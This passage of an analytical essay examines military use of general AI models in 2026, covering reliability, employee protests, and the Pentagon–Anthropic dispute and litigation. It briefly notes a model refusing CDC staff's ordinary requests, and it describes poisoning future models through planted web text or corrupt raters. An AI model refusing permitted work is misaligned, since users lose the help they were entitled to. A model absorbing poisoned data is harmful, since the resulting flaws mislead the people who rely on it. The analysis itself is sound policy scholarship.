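The security argument is stronger. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can "poison" a future model by planting text where developers are likely to collect it. The people who rate a model's answers during training can also corrupt the model, by accident or on purpose. Armed forces normally require traceability, a record of where every component came from and who handled it. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models lack such a record. They cite the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who did not recommend these models for operational use. The AI Now Institute extends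 the warning to dull tasks such as resolving IT tickets, because using the models for these can also endanger surrounding systems.

On accuracy, Khlaaf and West compare testing AI models with certifying aircraft. Regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. A high score on a set of puzzles therefore can't establish that a model is fit for selecting targets, and training a model to do everything gives it many more ways to fail. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview from August 2026, Khlaaf describes a case from Gaza in which a language model apparently took an Arabic word for "payment" to mean "payload", and people ended up on a target list, though somebody caught the mistake.

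Khlaaf also stresses that militaries chain several AI programs together, so one program's error becomes the next one's input. If four programs are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, and nobody checks their output, the whole chain is right only about 66% of the time. For this reason, Khlaaf thinks the dispute over company red lines distracts from the real problem, which is that the models fabricate answers.

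*Mind the Gap* dates from October 2024, and models have become far more capable since, so its claims about accuracy need new evidence. Its comparison with aircraft holds up better, because even a more capable model needs testing for the buyer's intended job.

If general models are the wrong tool, the obvious alternative is AI built for military use, especially at the front line. Defense One interviewed several people who sell or invest in such systems. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine who co-founded Smack Technologies, said that models like Claude cannot calculate which munitions must be where, and when. His company had just raised $32 million to train models on combat data. Other interviewees stressed that general models depend on the cloud. Sherman Williams, an investor, would rather have a model 85% as capable that still runs on a disrupted network than a better one in a data centre that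 troops cannot reach. The data centre may also not survive a war, as Iran had recently targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain.

These people have products to sell, but their point about networks doesn't depend on their honesty. Their claim that general models lack military knowledge is easier to dispute. A paper from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school argues that the Pentagon could fine-tune a general model (train it further for a given task), and that hiring many small developers instead risks wasting time and money on tools that adapt poorly. Some start-ups do nearly the same thing. Williams says the new firms make open-source models usable in classified settings. Such products would inherit any flaws in the original training data. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a model built only for the military would still make errors and could still leak data.

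The case for purpose-built models also works partly against restraint, because these models can run without the cloud. OpenAI presents its own models' dependence on the cloud as a safeguard that keeps them out of weapons. A model that doesn't need the cloud is more useful to troops under fire, but it is also much easier to put inside a drone. An army that accepted the whole case might buy less from OpenAI and Google but use more AI at the front.

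### Staff who withhold their work

Companies need skilled people to build their next models, and those people can refuse. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 by 10 March. The signatories wanted their leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, the same limits that Anthropic had defended.

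The letter was an attempt to solve the coordination problem among suppliers. Its signatories accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that the others would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Coordination lowers the chance that any company supplies the military, so it makes sense for staff to initiate it, but the signatories don't decide whether their companies supply the military.

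More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports that workers and organisers at Amazon and Microsoft joined similar appeals. Employees of rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal.

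On 27 April more than 600 Google staff went much further, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, which would rule out spreadsheets as well as targeting systems. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that they did so because developers cannot see what happens on classified networks, which would leave "trust us" as the only guardrail. A limit on two purposes does little for a supplier that cannot tell what its model is being used for.

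The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, and senior researchers from Google DeepMind, the people Google would find hardest to replace. A staff revolt had led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018. This time, according to the Fudan analysis, Reuters reported a day later that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose".

The best reply is that employees risk far less by asking their employer to refuse work than by refusing to do it themselves. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employs well over 150,000 people, and a few hundred signatures cannot stop it from delivering a model it has already trained. Resignations could slow the next model if enough hard-to-replace researchers left together. If they leave one at a time, the company keeps the staff who object least, and internal opposition weakens.

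### When a rival does not hold back

China shows few signs of similar restraint. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes a "Virtual AI Commander" at China's National Defence University, which officers consult in simulated exercises. It also reports that the PLA is testing language models to shorten the time between receiving data and acting on it. Better monitoring wouldn't change this, because, as Daley writes, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

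So restraint has to be the better choice even if the rival adopts. In the earlier payoff table, a state whose rival adopts gets 2 − h by adopting, where h is the harm to the owner, and 0 by abstaining. If people or other weapons can do part of the same job, the state instead gets r by abstaining, where r is the value of that substitute. It should then abstain whenever h + r is greater than 2. If h is 1.5, any substitute worth more than 0.5 is enough.

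Biological weapons passed this test for the United States because h was large and nuclear weapons made r large too. This helps explain why American restraint continued despite Soviet cheating. It probably also helped that for years the US government did not know the extent of the cheating.

The restrained state must also be able to notice the rival's lead and close it in time. The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude, so a state that kept its models and trained staff ready might start a forgone use within a year or so. That delay would be tolerable if the rival's advantage were modest, but accepting it would be reckless if Amodei is right that a lead in AI could become permanent. Daley notes that a leader who expects a permanent lead has no reason to accept monitoring either. Finally, the limit would have to be hard for a frightened government to remove, because officials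 will hear rumours of a rival's breakthrough long before anyone can check them.

Office work fails the first test because h is close to zero and clerks are a slow substitute. Weapons that choose their own targets come closest to passing, because their mistakes can kill the owner's troops and a person can still choose the targets wherever communications work. Jamming lowers r and better models lower h, so restraint on these weapons would last only if their sum stayed above 2 as both fell.

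## Whether governments or suppliers should set the limits

The people who argued over Claude in 2026 disagreed about who should set limits on autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. The Pentagon held that elected government and the law set the limits, and that a contractor must not hold a veto over operations. Anthropic and its supporters held that the law lags behind what models can do, that the maker knows best where a model fails, and that a company may decline a sale. Other critics rejected both views. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf called it worrying that companies were making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Several law professors add that a defence ministry should not make those decisions alone either.

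### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth put the Pentagon's position in writing on 9 January 2026, in a six-page strategy memorandum that is mostly about speed (Department of War, 2026). He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to have the latest models "deployed within 30 days of public release" and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". He reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend).

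Hegseth gave the acquisition office until 8 July to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He also required "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

The contract clause removes a supplier's right to object. The other order may go further and cover the refusals that developers build into their models, which is how Tillipman (2026) reads it in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. A contract document that The Intercept obtained supports her reading, since it contained a request for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract with the company.

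Neither order legalizes anything that was unlawful before. But during an operation, the government usually decides what is lawful. Tillipman points out that a contractor who disagrees can typically only dispute the decision afterwards, and that may take months or years.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither can dismiss the head of Anthropic. According to Lawfare, Emil Michael called the company's position "undemocratic" and said that no company would dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". This argument applies even if one distrusts the Trump administration. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, imagines a different president in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who want Anthropic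 to set limits because they like the ones it chose would also have to accept limits set by a company whose politics they detest.

The January memorandum, however, came from a cabinet officer rather than Congress, and Rozenshtein notes that Congress has set no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue. The Pentagon argues that Anthropic's two limits don't need to be written into a contract. Officials told CBS News that federal law already prevents mass surveillance of Americans and that internal policy already restricts fully autonomous weapons.

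Internal policy is a weak guarantee, because the department that wrote it can rewrite it. The directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) says this phrase leaves wide room for interpretation. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days. The Barrier Removal Board's power over non-statutory requirements might also extend to the directive. Michael told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing", which may be true but is a different argument from the claim that the rules already settle the matter.

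The Pentagon also worries about emergencies. According to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration say that Amodei once suggested officials should check with Anthropic during a missile attack. Anthropic calls this "patently false" and says that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence. Whichever account is right, limits based on categories cause trouble. A missile defence system may have to fire without waiting for a person, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons needs an exception, and somebody has to interpret it.

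Both sides say that the military should make operational decisions, and Anthropic describes its limits as covering "high-level usage areas" instead. They disagree over whether a limit agreed in advance amounts to a veto. Such a limit need not give the supplier a veto. Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that under Google's classified agreement the company's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but Google has no power to veto lawful operations.

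### The comparison with aircraft

When Hegseth met Amodei in February, he argued that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses its planes and that Anthropic should have no say in how it uses Claude, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*. Rozenshtein similarly argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to choose the F-35's missions.

In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, while AI is new and changes much faster. This argument supports his limit on autonomous weapons better than his limit on domestic surveillance. Aircraft makers publish limits on speed and load, and an air force that exceeds them knows it is taking a risk. Anthropic's warning that Claude is not reliable enough to run autonomous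 weapons resembles a limit of that kind. But Claude might do domestic surveillance very well, so Anthropic's refusal to support it is an objection to the purpose, and Hegseth says a supplier should not object on those grounds.

The comparison also fails in a way that supports the Pentagon's position. Boeing cannot easily change how a bomber flies after delivery, but a company that hosts a model can change it overnight. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how this gives suppliers power over military decisions. A supplier can build in refusals, change how the model handles a request through an update, or suspend access. Even a well-intentioned update may change which requests the model declines, and the user may be unable to find out why. Wei and Shu want states to own the software around the model, including its logs and approval steps, so that they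 can freeze a version, return to an older one or switch suppliers. The paper is conceptual and does not test this design.

The danger depends on who runs the model. It is smaller on classified networks, where Anthropic says it cannot update Claude on its own. The 30-day target creates a similar problem with the government's consent, because an agency that keeps installing new models also keeps introducing new refusals and errors.

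The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, connects these provisions with the Anthropic dispute.

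A government does not need "any lawful use" terms to protect itself from a supplier altering a model after delivery. A contract could forbid such changes and still name two purposes for which the buyer will not use the model. The danger of alteration is a good reason for the state to control versions and updates, but it has little bearing on who should choose the permitted uses.

### Anthropic's case

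The company's right to decline a sale is the easiest part of its case to defend. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) argues that a contractor can restrict how the government uses its products, because the two sides negotiate such terms. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that sellers of technology often restrict its use by region, industry or age, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Rozenshtein agrees that companies should not have to do work they find objectionable, provided they accept that they may lose the government's business.

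This right justifies a refusal, but it gives no company authority over how the government uses other products. If every leading developer refused together, as the employees hoped in their open letter, their decision would work much like a national rule that no voter had approved. A company's refusal is therefore easiest to defend when it has the least effect on what the government can do.

Amodei also claims that Anthropic is "a good judge of what our models can do reliably". Anthropic has surely tested Claude more than any customer has, but it cannot see how Claude performs on classified missions. Its knowledge is a strong reason to require it to tell the Pentagon where Claude fails. That knowledge justifies a right to forbid uses only if one believes the Pentagon would ignore the warnings. There are some grounds for believing this, because the Pentagon ranks speed above concerns about imperfect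 alignment.

Khlaaf thinks Anthropic is wrong to distinguish between autonomous weapons and decision support. If its models are too unreliable for the first, she argues, they are also too unreliable for the second, because often the only difference is a person who tends to defer to the machine. This goes too far if the person catches most mistakes. If a model picks the wrong target in 5 cases out of 100, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves one, while a reviewer who catches 20% leaves four. Anthropic's distinction therefore depends on how well people check the model's output, which Anthropic cannot see.

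Amodei also worries about autonomous weapons because constitutional protections in the armed forces rest partly on people who would disobey an illegal order (quoted in Salon, 2026). Permitting "any lawful use" relies on somebody noticing when a use is unlawful. Soldiers sometimes do, and replacing them with drones running a model that almost never refuses would probably remove that check.

### Ten million profiles from bought data

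Anthropic's claim that the law lags behind the technology is easiest to judge with an example. Suppose a US intelligence agency buys three datasets from data brokers, covering the phone locations, web browsing and purchases of ten million Americans. It then asks a model to combine them into a profile of each person, showing where they live, work, worship and shop, and their probable political views. US law treats each step differently.

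1. Buying the records. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court applied this to a week of location history that investigators had obtained from a phone company by court order. It did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to buy similar records on the open market. A 1986 statute restricts what phone and internet companies may hand to the government, but it leaves out many brokers that collect data from apps. Amodei states that the government can buy such records without a warrant. He is a party to the dispute, but agencies have relied on the same reading.

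2. Joining them. Location files often carry a device number instead of a name. That hardly matters, because a phone that spends its nights at one address and its weekdays at one office usually belongs to somebody identifiable. No general rule requires a warrant to analyse data that an agency already holds lawfully. The Pentagon's own intelligence rules tell officials to consider the volume and sensitivity of Americans' data, which is a safeguard but not a ban.

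3. Keeping the profiles. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, for example by attending a rally or a mosque. It makes exceptions for records that a statute authorises and for authorised law enforcement. This is probably the most serious legal obstacle to the project, but people who do not know that they have a profile are unlikely to sue over it.

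4. Acting on them. The government may not punish people for their opinions, and police need probable cause to arrest anyone. Another statute, the Posse Comitatus Act, limits the use of soldiers to enforce domestic law. None of these rules stops an official from using the profiles to decide whom to watch next.

The law is weakest at the second step. High labour costs used to protect people there, but AI makes the step cheap. If an analyst needed two hours for each profile, ten million profiles would take 10,000 analysts a full year. If a model could do each one for ten cents, the bill would be $1 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what Amodei meant when he told CBS News that such analysis "was just never useful before the era of AI".

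Pentagon officials say that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that they want Claude only for lawful purposes. In this case, both statements can be true only if "mass surveillance" does not include profiles made from bought data. If the project is lawful, an "any lawful use" clause lets the agency run it. The White House memorandum would not stop it either, since it prohibits only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress knows about these purchases. The House passed a bill to restrict them in 2024 but the Senate did not, which can be read either as permission or as a failure to act.

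Anthropic would refuse to let Claude build the profiles, though it supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The refusal covers only Anthropic's own models, and the company does not specify how many profiles count as "mass". Rozenshtein calls this a hard question, because AI-assisted analysis of public information might be exactly what agencies need to identify real threats.

Critics of both sides want Congress to decide, because a statute would apply whichever model the agency used. Khlaaf's concern about accuracy also applies here. Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million people are dangerous, and that the model flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous. The phrase "any lawful use" does not require the agency to work this out before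 using the model.

### Who decides while Congress is silent

All three camps appeal to Congress. Michael points to the laws it has passed, and Amodei told CBS News that a private company arguing with the Pentagon is "not tenable" in the long term and that setting these limits is Congress's job. They disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. The Pentagon treats whatever Congress has not prohibited as allowed, while Anthropic holds that a supplier that sees a danger may withhold its own product in the meantime. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes reversing the Pentagon's rule by requiring congressional approval before the executive deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

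A CBS News interviewer asked Amodei how Congress could keep up when AI moves so fast. He replied that there is "only catching up once", since only two issues need settling. That seems optimistic when the Pentagon wants new models every few weeks and each one may make another unregulated practice easier to carry out.

Even if setting the limits is a state's duty, states may not perform it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons comply with the laws of war, but Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) reports that only some do. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. Opinio Juris concludes that company guardrails cannot replace these reviews but can serve as an additional precaution. This gives companies a smaller role than Anthropic claimed but a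 larger one than the Pentagon's memorandum allows.

The right default may differ for the two uses in dispute, autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Waiting for Congress before using autonomous weapons could be harmful if an enemy fields them first, which is why Amodei does not rule them out. Waiting before building profiles of American citizens would do much less harm because, as he points out, domestic mass surveillance does nothing to help the United States catch up with its adversaries.

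## What happened when suppliers refused

If a supplier's refusal changes nothing, the military should still get much the same capability, at about the same time and on the same terms. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each refused some military work since 2018. Their power to stop the work differed because Google wrote software for the Pentagon, Microsoft hosted data for an Israeli intelligence unit, and Anthropic supplied a model that other companies ran.

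### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 Google took on a contract to help Project Maven recognise vehicles and other objects in drone video. Most of its staff learned of this from a Gizmodo article in March 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

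The Pentagon therefore had nine months to find a replacement while Google kept working. In 2019 The Intercept reported that another contractor would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Later that year Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken on the project. By 2024 Palantir held a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System.

Google's refusal changed Maven's supplier but little else about the project. Nobody has shown that it delayed Maven or made the software less accurate, though outsiders could hardly measure either effect. The Pentagon accepted no new limits on how it could use Maven. The protest made an obscure project famous, and people still cite the protest when technology workers object to military contracts.

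The contract was worth about $9 million at first, but executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, according to leaked emails. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. For some years the Pentagon had to build its targeting software without one of the world's best computer-vision teams.

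### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Some Microsoft employees had protested for months that this finding could not be right.

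The August article led Microsoft to open a second review with outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also said the reviewers had not read the customer's data and had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as those on storage in the Netherlands.

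As a cloud host, Microsoft could see how much a customer stored and could switch the service off, but it learned what the storage was for only when journalists with sources in Israeli intelligence reported it. Anthropic says that on a classified network it can neither see how much a customer stores nor switch the service off.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the data weeks before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit took the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If that is correct, the withdrawal made the unit change supplier and move its data in a hurry, but did not end the surveillance. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli defence ministry, including cybersecurity work, so the refusal probably cost it little. The public learned about the programme from the newspapers rather than from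 Microsoft, though Smith's announcement confirmed parts of their account.

### Anthropic's two limits and the February deadline

The courts have published far more about Anthropic's refusal than anyone has about the other two. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for some time. When its counterintelligence agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, the usage policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 the same policy let military users analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

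In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors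 "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

A buyer who merely disliked the terms could have dropped the contract. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity went much further, because it would have covered a contractor that used Claude only for payroll.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which dates from 2010, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of computer systems used for national security. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives officials a similar power that can extend to contracts across the government. Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of these powers, in September 2025.

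A company has 60 days to challenge a FASCSA exclusion and must file directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one before Lin in San Francisco.

The first rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the supply of AI to armed forces at war. From then on, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but military contractors could not use it on defence contracts.

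The final rulings split in the same way. On 27 August Lin decided nearly every claim for Anthropic without a trial, since the main facts were undisputed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Each court ruled on a different designation, so Anthropic is still excluded under the one the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

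### Why the judges disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin took this to mean secret sabotage. She held that a company does not become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

FASCSA instead refers to a person who "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply malice because of the words around it. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and held that the government need not find malice, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Both courts may be right, since they were interpreting different statutory language.

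They also had to decide whether Anthropic could manipulate Claude at all. In the four-page memo behind the designation, Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation. The government abandoned that claim after Anthropic showed that it has no access to a deployed model. The government also conceded to Lin that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

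The D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic's remaining influence over Claude was enough to justify the Pentagon's supply chain risk label. The company trains the model and could in theory supply an altered version. It also builds in restrictions, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation.

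Lin had considered similar incidents and found little substance in them. Claude had refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned one use of Claude in military operations. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

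If influence through training is enough, the same reasoning applies to Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could correctly answer that Anthropic had announced uses it would not allow, which gave it a motive the others lacked to build those limits into its next model. But the Pentagon already tests each new version before it enters service and decides when to install it. Lin found that officials had offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering, or that Anthropic had ever attempted it.

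The two courts disagree most directly on motive. Both accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public statements. Lin concluded that officials meant to punish the company for those statements. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin could not reconcile that email with a genuine fear of sabotage.

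The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, concluding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential. Hegseth made the FASCSA determination on the same day as the other one, according to the April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It is hard to see how speech could have caused one and had nothing to do with the other. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which included the phrase "Leftwing nut jobs" and the word "arrogance", and this may explain some of the difference between the rulings.

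The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have been warned first. Lin held that the Constitution entitled it to notice and a chance to reply, because officials had shown no emergency and a reply would have corrected their mistake about Anthropic's access. She also faulted Hegseth for sending congressional committees six identical letters that omitted the discussion of milder measures that section 3252 requires. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent, since the war with Iran began within days, and thought a chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough.

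The three appeals judges had indicated their positions months earlier, at the hearing in May. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision. Her dissent in September concerned FASCSA's definition of a supply chain risk, which the majority had read broadly enough to include Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

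### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers wrote that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). They also argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

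Many contractors evidently think it does. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without protection. CCIA makes a similar complaint about uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), though the trade association had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic also had support in court from 149 former judges, several former heads of the armed services' departments, and Rozenshtein. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief on the Pentagon's side.

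Such petitions usually fail, but the law firm thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November.

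### How long it took to replace Claude

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and by 1 May the Pentagon had its eight agreements for classified networks.

The Pentagon could sign contracts faster than it could change its software, and Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even as he called the company a danger to national security. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic's refusal did not end Claude's use in that war, and the company had never asked for that. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon was about to use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, so outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal prevented any such use.

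On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon missed that deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Sankar said in October that the products had been replaced.

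The whole move took about seven months. But Michael said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", probably by July at the latest. Maven, the system closest to targeting, therefore switched faster than the whole move, which weakens the argument that a refusal can delay the most sensitive uses for long. Lin's injunction may have complicated the timetable, although she had expressly allowed the Pentagon to switch.

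It is unclear whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But he was defending his own decision, and no published test compares the models on Maven's work.

The Pentagon may not have given up Anthropic's products completely. When CNBC asked on 20 November whether it still used Claude, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities". The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, and Michael has called it a separate matter that the whole government is handling.

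The most lasting change may be in how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael said that its first priority was now to have several models. The Pentagon can already switch between ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on classified networks, so it would lose much less time if one supplier refused. Anthropic could impose a delay partly because its model was the only one in place, and the next supplier to refuse probably won't have that advantage.

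### What the dispute cost

In declarations to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100% and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. The estimate assumed that measures Lin blocked in March would stay in force. Anthropic also said that more than a hundred business customers had asked about the designation, and that one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on work for the Food and Drug Administration.

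Investors did not seem to mind much. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, which Adevărul calls the largest sum any company has raised by going public.

Civilian agencies also returned to Claude, which the Treasury, the State Department and many others had begun to remove in the days after Trump's order. On 27 October the government and Anthropic announced a deal that gives agencies in all three federal branches, and state and local governments, a 40% discount on usage, Business Today reported. The deal does not lift the Pentagon's designation. By Anthropic's count, about 500 government organisations now use Claude, and weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February.

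The dispute left the Pentagon with months of work replacing software during a war, and a federal court ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First and Fifth Amendments. Contractors with FASCSA clauses in their Pentagon contracts may also need to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

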